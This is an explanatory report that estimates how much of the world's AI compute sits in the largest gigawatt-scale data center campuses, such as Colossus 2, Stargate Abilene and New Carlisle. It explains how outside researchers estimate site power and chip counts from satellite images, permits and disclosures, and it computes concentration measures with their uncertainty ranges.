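# How far frontier AI compute is concentrated in gigawatt-scale campuses

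## What a gigawatt campus is and why its location matters

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses chips specialised for artificial intelligence and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use these chips to develop AI models and run them for customers. The largest data centers are now campuses with an electrical capacity of around one gigawatt (a billion watts), as much as a city needs. Well-known examples are Stargate in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI); and an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

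AI compute is the combined capacity of all such chips, whatever work they do. It could be spread across thousands of ordinary data centers or be mostly in a few dozen campuses, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to govern, tax, protect or attack AI.

### From chip to campus

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about two quadrillion (2 × 10^15) calculations a second on numbers stored in eight bits, a compact format common in AI work. Later chips are faster and rival designs differ, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match its peak rate of 8-bit operations. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion is based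 on the chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

Chips exchange data faster when they sit close together, so engineers pack them into racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips on about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the power density of AI servers grew elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large machines outside the building then release it into the air.

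A building holds several hundred racks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each of the eight buildings at Abilene has 103 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computers and holds about 127,000 H100e. Epoch AI's chip records, which are also estimates, list 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips across the third and fourth buildings, an average of 50,400 chips, or 700 racks, per building.

A campus is a cluster of such buildings with its own substations and often its own power plant. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together, so a site is not necessarily a single large computer. By this definition, Abilene had 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e on November 1, 2026. The last quarter of that capacity is less certain. Oracle,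 the cloud company that owns the chips, said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI used the pace of the earlier openings to infer that the last two had opened. The total also excludes a neighboring 900 MW site, which Microsoft took up after OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there, according to Epoch AI. A looser definition would count the two as one much larger site.

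The 824 MW at Abilene is IT power, the electrical capacity of the servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead, and is usually 20 to 50% higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares six estimates between 139 and 190 MW and settles on about 147 MW of facility power for an Abilene building with 103 MW of IT power. Eight such buildings have nearly 1.2 gigawatts of facility power.

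The term "gigawatt campus" is loose because it can refer to facility power or IT power. Abilene reaches a gigawatt of facility power but not of IT power. In the data Epoch AI showed on November 30, 2026, only Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) and New Carlisle (1,037 MW) exceeded a gigawatt of IT power. Either could be below that, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

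### What a gigawatt contains and costs

At the density of Abilene's newer buildings, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 490,000 chips, or 1.2 million H100e. Sites with other hardware get less compute per gigawatt. Dividing estimated compute by estimated power gives about 0.8 million H100e per gigawatt at both New Carlisle and Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis where most of the chips are H100s. As a result, Abilene has more compute than New Carlisle despite having less power, so anyone measuring concentration has to state whether they are counting power or compute.

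The capital cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in the model that Epoch AI uses, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Per gigawatt of facility power, the cost is typically $30 billion, because some of that power runs cooling equipment rather than servers. Published figures often don't specify which kind of gigawatt they use. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on the financial site Investing.com, compares the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of about $35 billion with Nvidia's estimate of $50–60 billion. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia, which sells the chips, was referring to future generations.

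A rough check at Abilene gives costs close to Epoch AI's estimates. Bernstein priced a rack at $5.9 million, including its share of the physical infrastructure. If each of the eight buildings holds 700 racks, the campus would cost about $33 billion, compared with Epoch's estimate of $31.2 billion. The technology news outlet The Information, as quoted by the writer M.G. Siegler, reported that the buildings alone cost $1.4 billion each. Epoch's model assumes $12 billion per gigawatt, which implies $1.2 billion per building.

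Epoch AI calculates that owning a model one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The estimate is sensitive to how long the servers last, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion a year, some 7% of the total, based on the model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity, 14% overhead). An operator with billions of dollars' worth of chips can therefore afford expensive power, but it can't easily find a gigawatt in one place.

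Epoch AI compares the Abilene campus with Seattle, which uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or one gigawatt on average. The comparison slightly overstates the campus's electricity use, since data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity.

Campuses differ far more in land area than in power. According to Epoch AI's measurements from satellite images, Colossus 1, in a converted appliance factory, covers 0.39 square kilometres including its substations, Abilene covers 3.5, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cover about 11. Abilene uses nearly four times as much land per unit of IT power as Colossus 1, and its eight computing buildings cover a tenth of the site.

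The chips on a campus are used mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a recent training run for a leading model takes about 10^26 calculations. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, and a chatbot's response takes about 10^14 calculations. One training run therefore takes as much computation as about a trillion responses, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

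At its peak rating, which no real run sustains, Abilene could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. A campus that size can do much more than the final training of one model, and Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. A site's capacity therefore does not directly indicate the size of the model a company trains there.

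### Location, ownership, use and jurisdiction

Where the chips are is a separate question from who owns them, who uses them, and which state has legal authority over them. News reports tend to conflate these questions, usually by identifying a site with a single company.

At Abilene, building, owning, leasing and using the campus are split among five companies. The developer Crusoe built it. An asset manager, Blue Owl, and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure, own part of it. Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years and rents its chips there to OpenAI, according to the report that Siegler quotes. OpenAI, the company usually associated with the campus, owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

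A site can also change users without any chips moving. On May 6, 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would take more than 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The agreement covered all of the site's compute, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates at 276,000 H100e. It increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute, although SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, still owns the hardware.

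Both companies are frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models; the others are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These firms often rent from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Google and Meta are on both lists. The terms for a given site are often secret. Location is the best documented of the four. In a version of its database with 96 sites, Epoch AI names a country for every site, a chip owner for 90% and a user for 74%, though it lists some of these only as likely or speculative.

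Jurisdiction is harder to determine from a data center's location. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and, under the nationality principle of international law, over its own companies abroad. A data center in Norway with an American operator can therefore face claims from both countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. I would treat the second figure with caution because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute, included planned projects, stopped collecting data in 2024, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

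A legal claim is also not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, on the company's cooperation and on agreements between states.

### Why geography matters, and how to measure it

A campus's location also matters politically. Scholars of natural resources call oil a point-source resource because it is produced in a few places, and they hold that such wealth is easier for a few people to control than wealth produced everywhere, such as smallholders' crops. A campus resembles an oil field at least in that whoever controls the ground can cut the power, inspect the buildings or seize them. The owner cannot readily move the chips elsewhere, because they need power, cooling and reliable connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) places this constraint at the centre of national control over AI. The owner cannot hide a gigawatt site either, because its cooling equipment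 is visible from space, according to Epoch AI. The IEA reports that combatants have already targeted data centers in conflict zones.

How well the comparison with oil holds depends first on what share of the world's AI compute is in the largest sites, and whether that share is rising or falling. The simplest statistic is the top-k share, the fraction of all compute that the k largest sites hold. The effective number of sites takes account of every site's size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it gives the number of equal sites that would be as concentrated as the real ones. Suppose there were six sites, one with half of all compute and the others with a tenth each. The top-1 share would be 50%, the top-3 share 70%, and the effective number of sites 1 / (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²), or about 3.3.

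Record-breaking campuses do not by themselves show that concentration is rising, because companies have also been adding chips elsewhere. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.475 million by the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the single-site record at seven months for compute and ten months for power. If the world's stock of AI compute also doubled every seven months, the largest site's share would not change.

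## How the capacity of a site is estimated from outside

Operators seldom publish how many AI chips they have at a site, so outsiders estimate the number from what they can see and read. Epoch AI finds the sites, gathers evidence about their buildings and equipment, and uses it to estimate capacity in megawatts and H100 equivalents (H100e). The formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

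### Finding and dating the buildings

The researchers find leads on sites in company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. A lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

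From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse but has cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators and a substation. These clues help mainly when the analyst already knows roughly where to look, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are sharp enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres.

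Campuses open one building at a time, so an estimate needs each building's opening date as well as its size. At Abilene in March 2026, Epoch AI took the small number of cars beside the third and fourth buildings as a sign that the buildings were not yet fully operational. For a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies partly on the coloured streaks that turning cooling fans produce in the images.

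Permits provide partial evidence of a site's capacity. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists each generator's capacity and sometimes includes blueprints. Backup capacity is only a rough guide to a site's power, because the largest sites increasingly have less of it than their peak load. Permits also do not always match what is installed. In Memphis, SpaceXAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

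Company statements are the most direct evidence, but they can be badly wrong. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from April 3, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a construction date based on the press release would have been months too early.

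### From cooling units to power

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans, and built a statistical model that predicts the capacity of each unit. The next step is a single formula:

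IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The estimate allows for overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, then gives facility power. Without evidence from the site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

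One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from these figures. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard factors.

### From chips to compute

If the number of chips is known, nobody has to count fans:

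IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the other hardware in its server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The factor of 1.14 covers the remaining IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Compute follows from the chips' specifications:

H100e = total peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

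The divisor is the peak rate of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that rate, which applies to a mode called sparsity, in which the chip skips some zeros. Epoch AI halves the listed rate because, as far as it knows, most training runs for leading models don't use sparsity.

Colossus 2 is a convenient test of both formulas because SpaceX disclosed figures for it in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean server power, so IT power is 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW. Each processor performs about 5 × 10^15 operations a second, which gives 278,000 H100e in total.

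A disclosed chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 module contains two B200 chips, but companies often use the module's name for a single chip. If SpaceX counted modules rather than chips, the compute would be twice as high. That is unlikely, because 210 MW of power comes to 1.9 kilowatts for each processor counted, while two chips in Nvidia's standard rack draw at least 2.8 kilowatts.

Most sites have no chip count, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the site's power and infers their type from its records of what the owner had bought a quarter earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. A wrong guess about chip type can matter as much as a wrong power figure, given the gap in compute per gigawatt between Abilene and Colossus 1. Some of the ownership records come from Epoch AI's own site estimates, which could make the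 method circular, but Epoch AI says it leaves those records out at this step.

### The Abilene estimate

Six estimates of the facility power of an Abilene building range from 139 to 190 MW. Some are based on direct reports of the site's power, and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. Multiplying by eight buildings gives 1,112 to 1,520 MW for the campus. Epoch AI's preferred value of 147 MW per building gives 1,176 MW, which is near the bottom of that range, so on this evidence the true capacity could be further above 1,176 MW than below it.

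A later disclosure supports the corresponding IT figure of 103 MW. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that the six buildings it had delivered totaled 618 MW, exactly 103 MW each. This is not a fully independent check, because Epoch AI says that Crusoe, the developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, and Oracle may have been repeating the design figure.

The dates were harder to get right than the size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the database originally listed Abilene as reaching 600 MW of facility power, or four buildings, on April 1, 2026. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW of IT power was operational, which is only two buildings. The database had thus listed about twice the site's real capacity for three weeks. Epoch AI moved the 600 MW milestone to late May and the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

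### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 714 and 1,400 MW. The evidence for this factor is limited. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other values Epoch AI had for comparison, but it had tuned the model partly on those values, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new designs. Estimates based on the equipment's specifications can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

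The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The report is sympathetic to the method, and its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not an outside audit. But it does cite Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are hard to extract from satellite images. Chip counts and types still have to come mostly from documents or inference.

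Estimates for Colossus 2 also differ. For June 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 946 MW of IT power, using the S-1 filing's figures for the next expansion. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the gas turbines were about 850 MW and 900 MW, respectively. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceXAI had completed the expansion on time, which is plausible, but its published figure is higher than both equipment-based estimates.

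The worst known mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW. The cooling model doesn't apply to standard Amazon Web Services buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside.

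Projections add uncertainty about what the owner will build. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin campus would have four buildings and 3.3 GW of capacity by late 2027. That figure is facility power, which the database tracked in 2025. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected eleven buildings and 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, this corresponds to 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, so the projected size changed less than the completion date and the number of buildings.

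None of these methods shows who is using the chips. Colossus 2 has three users (Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself), and only 65% of the 248 chip records in Epoch AI's database include a user.

Capacity also differs from the electricity a site uses. The 96 sites in one version of Epoch AI's database had 15.1 GW of IT power capacity and 19.6 GW of facility power capacity. Sites usually draw 60 to 80% of their facility capacity, so these would draw about 12 to 16 GW.

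### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the compute at the sites it tracks with the total in its chip sales database. On December 3, 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. That uncertainty also applies to any site's share of world compute, so a campus with 10% of the tracked compute would have 4.6% of the world's, with a range of 3 to 7.9%, before allowing for errors in the estimate of the campus itself.

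The database's coverage has also grown quickly. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of world compute according to Epoch AI. Its total has since risen both because companies installed chips and because researchers found more sites, so the raw total can't be used to measure growth in compute.

Large sites attract journalists and show up clearly in images, so the database is more likely to miss small ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an inclusion threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at full buildout, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Most of the listed sites opened in 2024 or later, so older data centers with AI chips are largely absent. A share calculated only from the listed sites will therefore tend to overstate concentration.

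The main reason for caution about that conclusion is that large sites in China could be missing too. Most of the listed sites are American, and permits that are online in Texas may have no public equivalent abroad. For Horinger, Epoch AI combined satellite images with local government announcements and a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district were occupied. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on November 6, 2026, the site's estimated power fell from 184 to 170 MW and its estimated compute from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

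Planned sites enter the database only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. This excludes campuses that have only been announced, but it limits most projections to the next two or three years.

### Where one site ends and another begins

The number of sites depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's 10 km guideline is not a hard limit, and changing it can alter measured concentration even if no chips move. If ten sites have equal shares, the effective number of sites (one divided by the sum of squared shares) is 10. Treating two of them as one campus reduces it to 8.3. Merging sites with shares a and b adds 2ab to the sum of squared shares, so it matters most when both shares are large.

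Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, although both are in Memphis and SpaceXAI owns the chips at both. Counting them as one campus would add the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1 to the total for Colossus 2. Clusters of neighbouring Google sites could also be counted either as separate sites or as one campus.

The best boundary for a site depends on the purpose of the count. In a study of power failures or military attack, neighbouring campuses on the same grid connection should be counted as one site, even if rival companies own them. For training a model, the network between buildings matters more than the distance between them.

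### The earlier dataset

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus. They considered a fixed radius of two or five miles but rejected it because they didn't know exactly where most of the systems were. A single-building rule would have split well-connected campuses. They also considered counting any system that could train a large model, regardless of distance, but that would have required network details that companies almost never publish.

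The dataset from Pilz and colleagues covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, taken mainly from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of AI models. Automated searches of more than 20,000 websites produced some 2,500 possible systems for checking. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it opened. In March 2025 that meant 2,000 H100e, whereas 100 MW of recent hardware provides around 100,000. The older dataset therefore includes much smaller systems. It also covers a longer period, and Pilz and colleagues used it to estimate that leading systems' performance doubled every nine months.

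The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, and very unevenly. When they compared it with public estimates, they found that it included 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's H100s and less than 4% of Google's own TPU chips. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicising big installations, while Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had little reason to announce them. A ranking of companies based on these data would partly reflect how much each company disclosed.

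## How much of the world's AI compute is in the largest sites

The largest campus, Colossus 2, has about 4% of the world's AI compute, and the five largest together have about 13%. These percentages depend heavily on how much capacity is missing from Epoch AI's database, and the share of the top five could plausibly be from 8% to 23%.

### The five largest sites

Epoch AI gave these figures for the largest sites on November 30, 2026. The last column divides compute by power.

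| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| All five | | 4,419 | 4,851,000 | 1,098 |

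The order of the sites is less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so Abilene could have anywhere from 589 to 1,154 MW. The estimates for New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta all fall within that range, and Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta differ by only 1,000 H100e.

The ranking can also change within days. In Epoch AI's version of November 27, New Carlisle ranked first by power, Colossus 2 was listed at only 946 MW, and Prometheus was not in the top five. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia ranked fifth by power (473 MW), and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, ranked fifth by compute (637,000 H100e). Adding 300 MW to a campus takes months, so the jump at Colossus 2 probably reflects the timing of Epoch AI's updates more than construction in Memphis that week. Epoch AI's changelog shows a similar jump at Abilene, where the listed compute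 doubled between October 27 and November 1. Half of that increase was a correction for buildings that already existed.

The new figure for Colossus 2 is plausible but hard to confirm. With normal overheads, 1,246 MW of IT power would require 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile with satellite images from May 2026, lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2 and no grid connection, though more generation was under construction. In August, Epoch AI did not expect the next expansion until February 2027. If the site still had only 946 MW, it would fall behind New Carlisle in power but remain the largest by compute, with 1.11 million H100e.

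### From tracked capacity to world shares

The 99 sites in the November 30 data have 15.7 GW of IT power. Colossus 2, the largest, has 7.9% of that, and the top five together have 28%. Dividing the 15.7 GW by Epoch AI's coverage estimate of 46% (range 30 to 79%) gives about 34 GW worldwide. On that estimate, Colossus 2 has 3.7% of the world's AI power capacity (2.4 to 6.3% over the coverage range), and the top five have 13% (8 to 22%).

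Epoch AI measured the database's coverage by compute, so the 34 GW figure is right only if a gigawatt outside the database holds as much compute, on average, as a gigawatt inside it. Older chips do less work per watt, so the true world total in gigawatts is probably higher.

Repeating the calculation in H100e avoids this assumption but requires the total compute of the tracked sites. A copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia (2026) made for an interactive chart puts the total at 13.94 million H100e and 13.26 GW on September 1, or 1.05 million H100e per gigawatt. At the same ratio, the 15.7 GW of late November would be about 16.5 million H100e. (The copy also has a projection of 22.1 million for December 1, but it goes with a power projection of 17.9 GW, which turned out to be too high.)

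Dividing 16.5 million by 0.46 gives about 36 million H100e worldwide. By this estimate, Colossus 2 has 4.1% of the world's AI compute (2.7 to 7.1%), and the five largest sites together have 13.5% (9 to 23%).

Chip sales offer a rough check on the figure of 36 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held through 2026, the operating stock at the end of the year would be 31 to 42 million H100e. Colossus 2 would have 3.5 to 4.7% of it, and the top five sites 12 to 16%.

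The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but they are not independent, because the coverage estimate also uses the chip sales data. According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% confidence intervals in those data span a factor of about two. The sales total leaves out smaller chipmakers, which makes the largest sites' shares look too big. It also still includes chips that owners have retired, which makes the shares look too small.

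The share also depends on whether the world total includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. If the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 grew at the same rate, the total would be 52 million, and the top five sites would have 9% of it. This lower share is less useful for measuring concentration, because the site estimates count only operating capacity.

Errors in the site estimates matter less than coverage, at least for the top five. If the estimate for Colossus 2 were off by up to a factor of 1.4, the site's share of world AI power would be between 2.6% and 5.1%. If the errors at the five sites are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined estimate should usually be within about 17% of the true total. The errors would not cancel if Epoch AI's method consistently overestimated or underestimated large sites.

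### The effective number of sites

A top-five share says nothing about how the rest of the compute is distributed. Five sites with 13% could stand above fifty other large campuses or above thousands of small server rooms. The effective number of sites takes the whole distribution into account through the sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index and use to measure concentration in markets. With capacities in megawatts, the formula is:

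effective number = (total capacity)² ÷ sum of (capacity of each site)²

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI sites, so the calculation needs some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the 94 tracked sites below the top five are all the same size, which makes them 120 MW each, and that the 18.4 GW outside the database is in sites of 50 MW each, about 369 of them. The sum of squares then has three parts:

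- 4.17 million for the five largest sites
- 1.35 million for the 94 other tracked sites
- 0.92 million for the 369 untracked sites

The world's AI capacity is about as concentrated as it would be if it were split equally among 180 sites of 190 MW each. The figure of 180 is the square of the world's 34,130 MW, about 1,165 million, divided by the sum of the squared site capacities, 6.44 million. Counting only the tracked sites would give 45, which would make AI compute look four times as concentrated as it is.

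Concentration can also be measured by the number of sites needed to reach half of the world's capacity. Half of the 34 GW total is about 17 GW, more than all 99 tracked sites have combined. Under the same assumptions, reaching it takes those 99 plus 28 untracked sites, or about 130 in total.

| Measure | By power | By compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest site | 3.7% (2.4–6.3%) | 4.1% (2.7–7.1%) |
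| Share of the top five | 13% (8–22%) | 13.5% (9–23%) |
| Effective number of sites | 180 (70–370) | 170 (65–360) |
| Sites needed for half of the total | 130 (50–310) | 130 (50–320) |

The ranges show only the effect of coverage between 30 and 79%. For the compute column, each untracked site has 50,000 H100e.

The average size of the untracked sites is a guess, and it affects the number of sites needed to reach half of the total more than it affects the effective number. If these sites averaged 10 MW instead of 50 MW, the effective number would rise only to about 200, but the number needed for half would be about 240. If they averaged 200 MW, the effective number would fall to about 130 and the number needed for half to about 70. The effective number changes less because squaring gives most of the weight to large sites. The top five have 13% of the capacity but contribute 65% of the sum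 of squares.

The figure of 180 is somewhat too high because it treats the 94 other tracked sites as equal in size. In data that Epoch AI published with a chart in June 2026, 39 of the listed sites were operating, with a total of 7.7 million H100e (excluding a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site). Eight of the 39 had half of the compute, and the effective number was 22. For the sites below the top five, the sum of squares was 36% higher than if they had been equal in size. The same unevenness in November would lower the world figure from 180 to about 170. Even if the true sum for the 94 sites were double the equal-size value, the world figure would still be about 150.

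The choice of site boundaries has an effect of similar size. Counting Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as one campus would raise the largest site's share of world compute from 4.1% to 4.9% and reduce the effective number by power from 180 to about 160. If the untracked capacity included a single 1,000 MW campus that Epoch AI had missed, the top five's share of power would rise to 14% and the effective number would fall to a little under 160.

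None of these changes makes AI compute highly concentrated by site. At 79% coverage, the most concentrated case in the table, the five largest sites would still have less than a quarter of the total, and about 50 sites would be needed to reach half.

### Why compute is more concentrated than power

New campuses get new chips, which do more calculations per watt. SAT14, a Microsoft data center in San Antonio, shows the difference. In Globaia's copy of the data, it had about 13,000 H100e on 19 MW in 2024, when its chips were H100s. An expansion in March 2026 added 12,750 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which provide 32,000 H100e on another 28 MW. The old part has about 680 H100e per megawatt and the new part about 1,150, or 1.7 times as many.

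The gap is even wider across sites. Lake Mariner in New York, which Anthropic uses, had 293,000 H100e on 210 MW at the end of October, or about 1,400 H100e per megawatt, mostly from Google's TPUv7 chips. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei in northern China has 169 MW but only about 190 H100e per megawatt, because Epoch AI believes it runs on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Zhangbei is a large site by power, but it has about as much compute as a 28 MW building with B300s that CoreWeave, a cloud company, runs in Dalton, Georgia.

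Such figures depend on knowing the chip type. In June, Epoch AI's data gave Zhangbei about 130,000 H100e, four times the September figure.

The top five tracked sites have 28% of the power and about 29% of the compute, so concentration is similar by either measure. This is partly because New Carlisle, one of the five, uses Amazon chips that provide only 789 H100e per megawatt, compared with the tracked average of 1,050. Many smaller sites are also new. For example, the Australian company Firmus has 18,400 recent Nvidia chips in a 41 MW installation in Melbourne, which provides about as much compute per megawatt as the leading campuses.

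The difference is probably larger once older, untracked sites are included. About 19 million H100e are outside the database. If all of this compute ran on hardware like the old part of SAT14, it would need 28 GW rather than 18 GW, and the world total would be 44 GW. The top five would then have 13.5% of the compute but only 10% of the power.

That is an extreme case. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, over 60% of it is less than a year old, so many of the untracked chips must be recent too. The top five's share of power is therefore probably between 10% and 13%.

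### What is outside the tracked sites

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the sites it tracks hold 46% of the world's AI compute. The companies that own the giant campuses probably also own most of the other 54%. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's two campuses in Memphis account for about 5 of the 46 percentage points at tracked sites, which leaves the hyperscalers with at most 41. If they still own 71% of the world total, they own at least 30 of the 54 untracked points, or 55%. This conclusion depends on the coverage estimate. If the tracked sites held 79% of the world's AI compute, they could contain everything the hyperscalers own.

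Much of the hyperscalers' untracked compute is probably in cloud regions, which are groups of data centers that serve a cloud company's customers in one part of the world. Many of these data centers opened before 2024, earlier than the period Epoch AI mainly covers. Their owners can replace old servers with AI chips, which may not change how the buildings look from above.

Other AI clusters occupy part of a building that several companies share. SpaceXAI has one in Atlanta, with 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips drawing 17 MW. The cluster is publicly known because documents for a local development authority listed the chips, and Business Insider reported on the documents. Epoch AI doesn't use the building's cooling equipment to estimate the cluster's size because other tenants use it too. If a company rented similar space without asking for public support, there might be no public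 evidence of its cluster.

Supplying the missing 18 GW would take over a thousand clusters of that size. An average of 40 to 50 MW seems more realistic, which is about the size of SAT14 or a CoreWeave installation in southern Norway with 50,000 H100e. However, the small sites in the database are a biased sample because it includes only those that researchers managed to find.

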